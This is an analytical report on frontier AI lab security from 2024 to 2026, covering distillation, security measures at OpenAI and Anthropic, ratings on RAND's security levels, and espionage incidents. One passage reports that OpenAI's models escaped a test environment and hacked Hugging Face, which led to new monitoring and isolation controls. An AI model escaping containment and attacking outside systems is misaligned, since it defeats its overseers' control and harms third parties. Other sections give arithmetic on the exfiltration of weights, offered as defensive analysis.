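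Just Security, an online journal on national security law, notes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from a given distillation campaign, which probably varies with the capability sought and the skill of the lab doing the copying. A distiller gets examples of good answers, but not the training code, the data pipeline or the results of failed experiments. The accusers have interests at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the Chinese firms they accuse, and the House Homeland Security Committee was making a case for an American alternative to Chinese models when it found that much of China's apparent progress depends on extracted capabilities. The committee also blamed American firms for helping to supply the data on which Chinese models train, another route that doesn't require espionage.

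The scale of distillation is also modest evidence against theft of model weights. A company that had the weights of Claude Opus could generate as many answers as it liked on its own computers, so it would have little reason to run thousands of fake accounts and risk being cut off. This is weaker evidence against theft of methods, because a company could use stolen methods alongside distilled answers. It also doesn't rule out that an intelligence service has the weights and hasn't shared them with Alibaba.

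Nobody can tell from the length of the gap which of the five routes a Chinese lab took. Suppose an American lab discovers a method in January and releases a model based on it in July, and a Chinese lab matches that model in December. The public sees a five-month lag. The Chinese lab could have stolen the recipe in March and spent nine months preparing its own training run, or it could have spent the five months after the release distilling the model or working out the method from published hints. It could also have learned the method from a researcher who changed jobs in the summer.

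The timing of the first Chinese use is more informative. Distillation can begin only once outsiders have access to a model, but a spy can pass on a method while it is still secret. If a Chinese lab repeatedly used American inventions before their release, there would be strong grounds for suspicion, though investigators would have to rule out independent discovery in each case. R1 came after o1, so it doesn't fit that pattern, but this is only weak evidence against theft. A lab that received the stolen method in early 2024 would still have needed time to build a model with it.

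American labs could also plant slightly different false details in copies of internal documents and watch for them in Chinese papers and code. A match would show that a secret had got out, and perhaps through whose copy. Because Chinese labs publish so many weights, researchers can check their models for unexplained similarities to American ones, which would help to detect a stolen model that someone had retrained and renamed. If American labs cut off the distillers effectively for six months and the gap widened, that would point to distillation. If the gap stayed the same, the other four explanations would remain possible, and only evidence about particular people, files or intrusions could decide between them.

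## How did the labs change their security afterwards?

Between the summer of 2024 and late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted many of the precautions that Aschenbrenner had said were missing. Almost all public information about this comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed insiders who spoke to journalists. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have said much less.

| Date | Lab | Change | Evidence |
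|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Board sets up a safety and security committee | Company statement |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | A former head of the National Security Agency joins the board | Company statement |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Committee becomes independent of management | Company statement |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | List of planned controls | Company statement |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, Meta | Policies on protecting dangerous models | Company statements |
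| March 2025 | OpenAI | Hired attackers test its defences continuously | Company statement about an outside check; no results published |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard takes effect | Company statement; some outside audits, no detailed results published |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Closed-off projects, fingerprint scans, isolated systems | Press report based on unnamed insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3 of its safety policy | Company statement |
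| August 2026 | OpenAI | Tighter controls on its own models after they hacked another company | Company statement |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Staff training about spies becomes public | Press report based on unnamed insiders |

### OpenAI's committee, its general and its testers

On 28 May 2024, about a week before the essays appeared, OpenAI (2024) announced a committee of Altman and three other directors and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Its outside advisers included John Carlin, the lawyer who had criticised smaller AI companies in Axios that March.

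On 13 June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). Nakasone, a retired general, had led both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, so he knew how states break into networks. His appointment didn't itself fix any security weakness, but it gave the board a member who could judge concerns like those Aschenbrenner says OpenAI reprimanded him for taking to the board.

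The review ended in September. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee. Altman would no longer be a member, and the committee could delay the release of a model. The company was vaguer about security itself, saying it was "pursuing" stricter separation of information between teams and hiring more people to monitor its systems around the clock.

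OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) announced that the security firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on the company's office network, cloud systems and live services. OpenAI also raised the top reward for outsiders who report a serious security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. The new reward is ten times what RAND assumes a professional opportunist spends on a whole operation, so it should tempt some opportunists to report a flaw instead of using it, but an intelligence service could easily pay more.

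### The clampdown of 2025

The best-known changes are OpenAI's, which the Financial Times reported in July 2025. Several people close to the company described stricter staff vetting and tighter control of sensitive information, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which apparently reproduces the opening of the Financial Times report. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds stricter entry rules at data centres, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) gives the fullest list of the other measures.

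| Measure | How it works | What it makes harder | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tenting" | Only people cleared for a project may see its code and data or talk about it | Gossip between teams; a spy who works on something else | Betrayal by someone inside the tent |
| Fingerprint scans | The door opens only for the person on record | Using a borrowed or stolen badge | An authorised person with bad intentions |
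| "Deny-by-default" connections | An internal system can contact only internet addresses approved in advance | Malware that sends files to a thief; uploads to a private account | Photographs of a screen; misuse of an approved address |
| Air-gapped systems | The computers have no link to outside networks | Hacking from abroad | Someone who can reach the machines |

Two of these measures would have hindered Linwei Ding at Google. The colleague who swiped Ding's badge for him could not have faked his fingerprint as easily, and a blocked connection would have stopped uploads to a personal account even when the monitoring software failed to recognise the files.

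Some of these measures predate 2025. In 2024, OpenAI said that its research network could connect only to approved addresses, so the report probably describes an extension of that rule. OpenAI also used tenting that year for o1, codenamed Strawberry.

Retellings of the Financial Times report differ on how much of OpenAI's infrastructure was isolated. SiliconANGLE writes that OpenAI had isolated parts of it. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, gives the impression that the company's computers in general were cut off from the internet, and describes airlocks like those in industrial cleanrooms. He seems to have confused an airlock with an air gap. SiliconANGLE's version is more plausible, because a company that serves hundreds of millions of people online can't keep most of its systems offline.

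Tenting slowed people down. One insider said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", though over time OpenAI let more people see the specific things they needed. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and that the wider fear of espionage had raised concerns about xenophobia, since much of Silicon Valley's technical staff is of Asian descent. OpenAI hasn't published any measure of the lost time, so Aschenbrenner's guess that good security would reduce research speed by a tenth remains untested.

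OpenAI's next big security changes followed an incident in July 2026, when its own models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training and announced new security protocols (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, these included isolated test environments and more monitoring, and OpenAI now watches for risky actions whenever its model Astra works as an agent, even in training. OpenAI designed these controls to stop models from escaping. Some of them should also make a model harder to steal, but they do little to protect a training method that an employee remembers.

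### What employees learn about spies

The autumn 2026 reports about spy training at OpenAI come from a Wall Street Journal article by Georgia Wells, Erin Woo and Meghan Bobrowsky, which Mint republished. The article relies on people familiar with the training, and cites an OpenAI spokesperson only as saying that the company has a security team with experience in insider risk and related fields.

According to the article, OpenAI warned its staff that outsiders might offer them money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them. It asked them not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to fit privacy screens so that strangers on a train couldn't read their work, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone had recruited the cleaners. To show how persistent spies can be, the trainers described how a foreign intelligence service sent a woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel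 room in Russia. When he refused her, it sent another woman and then a young man.

The advice is easy to follow, and it covers both the leaks Aschenbrenner complained about in 2024, such as talk at parties, and Andreessen's scenario of bribed cleaners. It won't help against an employee who wants to sell secrets. The article says Anthropic and Google gave similar warnings, but it provides no details and doesn't say when any of the training began.

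### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's changes follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it adopted in September 2023, nine months before the essays. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and requires a higher level when a model crosses a defined threshold of dangerous capability.

Anthropic's public history of the policy includes an October 2024 list of controls it planned for the third level, ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2026). The company called the list non-binding and said many of the measures were already in place. Employees would have different levels of clearance, which would also govern access to training techniques. Aschenbrenner had asked for this in June. Anthropic also planned to put fake model weights on its network as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

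Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. Filters that block such help are useless once someone has stolen the weights, so the company also strengthened its protection of the weights.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the most important of more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. A hacker who takes over one account therefore can't reach the weights with that account alone. Employees' computers run only approved programs, which blocks simpler malware sent by email. Changes to the most sensitive code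 need extra reviews, which makes it harder to insert a back door.

Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called this control preliminary and expected the limit to become low enough "over time" to make theft very hard to complete unnoticed, so the limit was not yet that low in May 2025. The company added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on isolated networks, which RAND expects only at SL5.

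Some of Anthropic's figures and plans show how recent its security effort was. ASL-3 calls for 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security, and Anthropic counted 5.2 per cent, including "security-adjacent" jobs. Its remaining tasks included reducing exceptions to its own controls.

Outside auditors had checked some of this. Anthropic held certificates such as ISO 27001, which confirm that a company runs a recognised system for managing security. Many ordinary software companies hold them too. Auditors had separately reviewed the first design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements that Anthropic called important but didn't describe.

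### The states and insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers activists, criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state hackers who attack many targets at once, but not states that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by recruiting an insider. Anthropic reasons that a model at this level should not add much to what a state can already do. In 2023 it had promised that at this stage even states could steal its weights only at significant expense, but the standard it activated two years later no longer included that promise.

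On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, the company narrowed the standard again by changing a footnote about insiders. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which the company defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

Anthropic called the revision minor, but the word "sophisticated" is misleading. The definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to the relevant systems rather than skill, so a trained spy in the marketing department would count as a basic insider.

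Critics objected that a large share of the technical staff might have such access, and Anthropic hadn't published the number. They also pointed out that criminals, whom the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account. If a lab doesn't aim to stop its own researchers, it is harder to believe that it can stop a gang that has hijacked a researcher's computer. Requiring a second person to approve access partly addresses this objection, provided nobody can bypass the requirement.

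The timing also raised suspicion that Anthropic's controls would have failed the old standard on release day. No public evidence confirms or refutes this. Anthropic may instead have met the old standard temporarily and found it too burdensome to maintain.

The journalist Garrison Lovely had reported a different broken promise in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). In 2023 Anthropic said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but by Lovely's account it had not done so when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. In a comment below the article, Lovely called the change about insiders the more significant retreat.

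### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. In March 2025 it said that models would need more than ASL-3 if they could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI progress. Models with the second capability are close to the kind whose theft Aschenbrenner feared most.

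Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

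Anthropic still lists stronger security as a goal. It now publishes a roadmap with security goals, on which it grades itself, and periodic reports on the risks of its models. Missing a goal doesn't oblige it to pause, though in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate.

There is a reasonable case for the change. By RAND's account, nobody could yet build SL5 in 2024, so a company that promises to stop until it is safe from the best-resourced states may be promising to stop for years while rivals with weaker security carry on. This is the tragedy of the commons that Aschenbrenner described, and Anthropic at least recognises it in its recommendations to the industry.

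Critics reply that the old promise was worth having because keeping it could require sacrifice. If a company drops the promise when the sacrifice approaches, it was not much of a constraint. Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Lovely had made a similar point about the previous version, quoting a senior safety researcher at a leading lab who predicted in early 2024 that voluntary rules would work only until AI came close to human level, when competition would override them. Anthropic did at least announce and explain this change openly, which it had hardly done with the footnote.

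### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, replacing its own five security levels with RAND's. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could take over the work of Google's AI research teams.

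These were recommendations to the whole industry, and Google said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Google was probably already near SL2 in 2024, so the framework called for little additional security until its models began to speed up AI research. Google set a higher standard for the models Aschenbrenner worried about than for the rest, but that standard was one level below the protection he wanted.

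Meta published its Frontier AI Framework the same month. It promised to limit access to high-risk and critical-risk models to a small group and to protect them against hacking and theft. For critical-risk models, it would do this as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta didn't name a security level or a class of attacker, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

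xAI was more definite but also brief. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 it said that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That is roughly the standard RAND sets at SL3, if one leaves out insiders. xAI offered few details to support the claim, and it did not claim to be able to stop a state.

### Did the essay cause any of this?

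How the labs changed their security matters for judging Aschenbrenner's forecast that the key breakthroughs would leak within two years. He assumed the labs would not take even easy precautions. If they took them because of his warning, he deserves some credit even if the forecast was wrong.

Several of the changes resemble his recommendations and came after the essays, but much of the work was already under way. Anthropic's policy dates from 2023. OpenAI formed its committee a week before the essays appeared, and Nakasone joined the board nine days after, which is little time to choose a new director. The February 2025 frameworks are more simply explained by the Seoul commitments of May 2024, whose signatories agreed to publish safety policies before the next summit, held in Paris that February.

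The best evidence suggests that OpenAI's clampdown was a response to DeepSeek. A person close to the security team said that the episode in January 2025 "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop. But DeepSeek cannot be the reason OpenAI tented o1, which it released four months before R1. The new fingerprint scans and closed projects also would not have prevented distillation, which is what OpenAI accused DeepSeek of. DeepSeek's success may have alarmed OpenAI more generally, by showing that a Chinese company could make good use of whatever it learned.

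OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular incident. A company would have reason to say this even if there had been one, since naming an incident would invite questions about what it had lost. The Decoder writes that OpenAI was also responding to American officials' warnings about industrial espionage.

Competition for staff probably also contributed to the tighter security. Wilkins notes that Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers, reportedly with signing bonuses as high as nine figures. A researcher who has seen only one project can take less to a rival, so tenting protects a lab against Meta as well as the MSS. But Meta's hiring spree began only weeks before the Financial Times report, too late to explain measures that had been developing since 2024.

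Customers may plausibly have influenced the changes, though nobody at the labs has described their role. OpenAI had signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense about a month before the report, and investors valued the company at about $300 billion. Either the contract or the valuation would have required better security, even if no one had mentioned China. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The law may explain some of what the labs have published since, but not their earlier security measures.

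The best documented cause of the changes is the models' growing abilities, which the companies cited at the time. Anthropic activated ASL-3 out of concern that its model might help people make weapons, and OpenAI tightened its controls in 2026 after its models had hacked another company. Aschenbrenner had predicted that more capable models would need better protection. But both labs were responding to what a model might do in the wrong hands or by itself, which would be a concern even without Chinese espionage.

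None of the OpenAI or Anthropic announcements described here mentions Aschenbrenner, though he may have influenced the labs privately. The memo he sent to OpenAI board members in 2023 may have mattered more than anything he published. Internal budgets or minutes from the summer of 2024 could show whether his essays changed any decision. Without them, the most telling remark is from the AI governance expert who told Goldman that the essays expressed what people inside the labs already believed. If that is right, the essays and the new security measures may both have come from those existing beliefs.

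## How strong is lab security at the end of 2026?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. Daily Sabah attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its questions.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined the defences of both firms, gave a slightly harsher assessment on the record. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, gave no rating but said the labs could do a lot more and that someone should require them to.

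Two other estimates are close to these. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. In a talk called *Security*, a researcher guessed that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced had perhaps begun some SL4 work. He stressed that nobody had stated this publicly. All these estimates use RAND's scale and may draw on the same insiders, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate inspections would be.

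SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, but not a standard operation by a leading state service. If the ratings are right, an MSS team that chose OpenAI or Anthropic as its target for the year would have a good chance of getting the weights. It would still have to work for them, so the theft would not be "trivially easy".

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the task required companies and governments to keep working together. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small Pakistani technology site, adds that Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, because RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. None of the other accounts cited here mentions this objection. If it is accurate,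 the "reviews" were outside estimates, which may have missed good alarms but also unpatched servers and exceptions to the rules. Actual security could therefore be better or worse than RAND estimated.

### What Anthropic says about itself

The dispute over the rating is narrow, since Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 rules out anything above SL3. According to Faisal, the report says that the company's security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 is not good enough. Two kinds of attacker are "out of scope" for the current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, in the broad sense Anthropic gave the term in May 2025, and states that use new chains of zero-day flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and attackers chain several together to get from, say, an employee's browser to a protected server.

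Anthropic's standard excludes insiders, which may explain Rosen's "not even fully". RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an employee with access, so Anthropic could meet its own standard and still fall short of SL3. The standard also excludes zero-day chains, but it still covers state hackers who rely on known flaws and stolen passwords. A leading intelligence service can plausibly find or buy new flaws with the budget that RAND assumes for a standard operation, so the standard mostly covers states when they make a limited effort.

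Anthropic also said that no frontier developer meets the higher bar, which is probably true. xAI's 2025 security claim covered only non-state attackers, and Anthropic had little to gain from telling customers that a determined government could take its models. However, Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences, and the statement makes its own shortfall look normal.

### What a limit on outgoing data protects

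Of the controls Anthropic introduced with ASL-3, only the limit on how fast data can leave still helps after a thief has got past the others. The lower Anthropic can set that limit, the more it helps.

A lab that serves customers has to let text out. Suppose a cluster of computers produces a million tokens per second for all its users, at four bytes each. The lab then can't cap outgoing data below 4 megabytes per second without cutting off customers. Suppose also that the weights take up 2 terabytes, or half a terabyte if the thief rounds them off and accepts a somewhat worse model. The table shows how long the theft would take if the thief could disguise the weights as normal traffic. All the figures are invented.

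| Share of the traffic the thief can use | Full weights (2 TB) | Compressed weights (0.5 TB) | Written description of a method (15 KB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 days | 1.4 days | 0.004 seconds |
| 10% | 58 days | 14 days | 0.04 seconds |
| 1% | 19 months | 5 months | 0.4 seconds |

The limit on outbound data only slows a theft, so the security team still has to notice it before it finishes. If the team has a 2 per cent chance each day of noticing the leak, it will catch a 58-day theft about 69 per cent of the time and a 14-day theft about 25 per cent of the time. A thief therefore gains a lot by compressing the file. The lab gains just as much by spotting disguised traffic sooner, or by keeping its newest model on machines that serve no customers and need to send out almost nothing.

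Someone could copy out a written method in under a second, even at the slowest rate in the table. They could also describe it aloud: at 150 words a minute, a 2,000-word recipe takes about 13 minutes to explain. A hidden recorder that stores speech at 2 kilobytes per second would record 58 megabytes in an eight-hour day, so a year of meetings would fit on a 32-gigabyte memory card. The December ratings concern model weights, so a lab could reach SL4 and still have researchers leaking its best ideas.

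### Computers that belong to someone else

A lab's controls also matter less if it keeps copies of the weights on computers it doesn't own. Anthropic sends its weights to cloud companies, which run the models for its customers. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, argued that this probably violated Anthropic's own security policy. He thought the cloud companies almost certainly did not meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, and that it was probably possible for them to get at the weights if they really wanted to. He argued that the standard required Anthropic to withstand this kind of attack.

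Jason Clinton, of Anthropic's security team, replied briefly that the change of 14 May 2025, which removed sophisticated insiders from the standard, dealt with the concern. He added comments off the record. From this and a comment by another Anthropic employee, Habryka inferred that the company counted the cloud providers' staff as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders. He found this odd because, taken literally, it meant Anthropic would not count it as a security incident if Microsoft's chief executive downloaded Claude's weights to his own computer and studied how the model was built.

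Others defended the technical arrangement. As one of them understood it, the weights run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware meant to keep out even the machine's owner, and do not sit unencrypted on the cloud company's servers. A separate tamper-resistant device hands over the decryption keys only when needed, and the machines are in a guarded data centre. He asked Habryka which specific attack these measures would fail to stop. That is a fair question, but he was describing his understanding of the system, and Anthropic has published too little for outsiders to check it.

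Clinton's reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke its promise, if one accepts the new wording, but it doesn't make the weights any safer. If the MSS stole them by recruiting an engineer at a cloud company, the loss would be the same whether or not Anthropic's policy had excluded that engineer.

Storing the weights with more companies can also raise the risk of theft. If three companies hold the same weights and each has a 95 per cent chance of resisting a serious attempt in a given year, the chance that all three resist is about 86 per cent, assuming attempts on all three and independent outcomes. But moving the weights to a lab's own servers might not help, because the big cloud companies have more security staff and experience than a young lab. State hackers have read the emails of Microsoft's executives, which suggests that size alone doesn't guarantee security.

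Habryka's argument is therefore strongest as a criticism of what ratings measure. An assessor who examines only Anthropic's offices and networks misses other places from which someone could steal Claude.

### The recorder behind the television

The best public test of a lab's physical security came in autumn 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government there. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted.

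Prosecutors accuse a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. Security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that he had searched internal systems for executives' calendars and meeting rooms. Someone had also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous recorder and encrypting memory cards. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and looked behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second recorder and his identification in a bag he had left unattended.

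The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He faces up to five years in prison on a charge of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent.

In mid-October, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the authorities had not publicly established that the Saudi government took part in the alleged attempt or that any information had reached it. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors now allege the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country. They also say a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets that the engineer's wife and infant son used to fly to Saudi Arabia in October. If true, these allegations make a state operation more likely, but they don't show that anyone in Riyadh ordered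 the recording.

The case tells us something about OpenAI's defences whoever was behind it, since a Chinese agent would face the same ones. Prevention seems to have failed. By the prosecutors' account, an engineer planted a device in a room he had no right to enter, more than a year after OpenAI had begun fingerprint scans and stricter vetting. The company had hired him in the same month that the Financial Times reported those measures. (His entry on 5 October is harder to interpret. OpenAI had already found the first recorder, and it may have left the door open to see who came back.)

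Detection worked much better. If OpenAI's dates are right, the recorder was in place for about two days, whereas Linwei Ding copied files at Google for months before anyone there knew. But a foreign object in a room is easier to recognise than one more upload among millions. It also matters how the staff found the recorder. If a routine sweep found it, another sweep would probably find the next one, but a technician who happened to look behind the television would have been lucky.

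The alleged methods were also clumsy. A trained intelligence officer would be unlikely to leave a spare recorder in a bag with his identification, or to research the job on an account that investigators could trace to his household. Like the Ding case, this one involves apparent carelessness, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would fare against a careful spy.

### A leaked key and a chat system

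The recorder threatened a lab's secrets from inside the building. Two incidents at Anthropic began with outsiders whose access or software it relied on.

In April 2026 contractors obtained a key that gave access to Anthropic models, though not to their weights. Programs use such a key as a password to the company's servers, and whoever holds it can put questions to a model and collect the answers, much as the distillers did with their false accounts. The incident shows that Anthropic's control over who could use its models was weaker than its control over who could copy them. RAND's scale measures protection against copying, which held as far as anyone knows. Misuse of a key is also easier to detect and stop than use of stolen weights, because the questions pass through Anthropic's own servers, which can record them, and the company can cancel the key as soon as it learns of the problem.

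The second incident is more relevant to methods. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in his late-October blog post *AI #192* that red-teamers, friendly hackers who test defences, had got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' software. Slack is a commercial chat service, and Mowshowitz says that both Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work on it. He called this the scariest hack of the period, but doesn't say which channels the testers could read.

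More than three years after the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, outsiders could still get into Anthropic's internal conversations without touching its best-guarded systems. Unlike in the OpenAI case, the intruders were friendly, so Anthropic had the chance to learn how they did it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a recent cluster of incidents at Anthropic as more concerning than the OpenAI break-in.

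### What Anthropic did in November

Four days before the Financial Times published its report, Anthropic's chief executive announced a new round of voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes laws for frontier AI. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, partly to better protect its weights. It has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It is replacing some outside software with its own, which would remove the kind of weakness that the testers used to get into Slack.

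Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner wanted research protected first, but at the end of 2026 the most restricted clusters are for the models, and much of the protection for research is still only planned.

The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said this was representative of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. Mathur doesn't report how many were serious, and some may have been trivial. If the search found 90 per cent of the issues, about 2,000 remain, and if it found half, about 18,000 do. The number does show that Anthropic's systems had many more faults when it activated its ASL-3 standard than its list of controls would suggest.

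The postponement gives a first real figure for how much such work slows research. Aschenbrenner guessed that good security would reduce research speed by a tenth, and six weeks is about 12 per cent of a year. The comparison is loose because Anthropic delayed one training run while other research went on. It also used the time to work on its models' behaviour, and moved some of the more than 100 employees it reassigned to that work. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

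He said that no security incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. That is useful, but it can't cover an intruder nobody has noticed. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. If their job includes security, they could settle how the defences look from the inside, which the December ratings left open. They would also be a few more people an intelligence service might approach.

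### Startup-grade or state-proof?

If "startup-grade" means the security of an ordinary young software company, it no longer describes how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their model weights. Few such companies require two people to approve access to a file or watch for disguised outgoing traffic. The ratings in the Financial Times don't cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and there is still too little public evidence to say much about those labs' security.

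The evidence also doesn't suggest that amateurs could steal a frontier model today. The labs' methods seem less secure. The table gives a rough judgement of how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models and methods. It is based on the ratings, company statements and incidents above, and an inspector with full access might well change some of the entries.

| Attacker | Model weights | Training methods |
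|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Very probably fails | Probably fails, unless someone talks |
| Crime syndicate | Probably fails | Could plausibly succeed through chat systems or outside software |
| Disloyal employee with access | Faces real obstacles; might succeed | Succeeds if he can remember the method |
| Standard state operation | Has a good chance | Very probably succeeds |
| Top-priority state operation | Very probably succeeds | Very probably succeeds |

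Aschenbrenner's phrase is still right in the sense that security is too weak for what it protects, and the shortfall may have grown. The labs' secrets became more valuable in the same week as the Financial Times report. On 2 December the National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Gupta goes further and writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards. Faisal notes that a rival state could steal the same discoveries. A mathematical discovery is as easy to carry as a training method, so the bandwidth limits that protect the weights would not prevent its theft.

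Labs are not close to being secure against state attackers. Rosen told the Financial Times that reaching the higher security levels would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling the supply chain and giving fewer employees access. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* quotes her as saying that this would slow model improvement and carry a real economic cost. Anthropic's new clusters are a step in that direction, but the company claims only that they make theft harder.

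If the leading labs were around SL2 in mid-2024 and are around SL3 now, they took about two and a half years to advance one level. At that pace, a crude estimate is that they would reach SL5 at the end of 2031. SL4 and SL5 are much harder to reach than SL3, which suggests a later date, but government help and AI tools that find thousands of flaws could bring it forward. Aschenbrenner expected the models most worth stealing to arrive by 2027.

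## Does the essay exaggerate the threat or aim it too narrowly at China?

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They had in mind the claims about Iraqi weapons that the Bush administration used to win support for the 2003 invasion. Critics who allege threat inflation usually add that the alarm helps someone promote a policy or make money.

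Whether someone profits from a warning is weak evidence about whether the warning is justified. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) looked at who stood to profit from American warnings about cyberattacks. They describe communities in 18 states competing to host the military's new Cyber Command, one of which began by building an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's CITP research centre, concedes that contractors were after the money but points out that researchers had been discussing the same weaknesses long before. Similarly, Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is a reason to check his claims but not to reject them.

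Aschenbrenner also seems to believe what he writes. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, separates people who knowingly exaggerate a threat from people who think it enormous and appeal to fear so that others will act. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo, written before he had a fund, puts him in the second group. But Rosenberg thinks sincere alarm can also become hard to control. In 1947 President Truman presented communism as a global threat to win aid for Greece and Turkey. A year later his opponents used that argument to make him approve money for China's Nationalists, which he had warned would be "pouring money down a rat hole".

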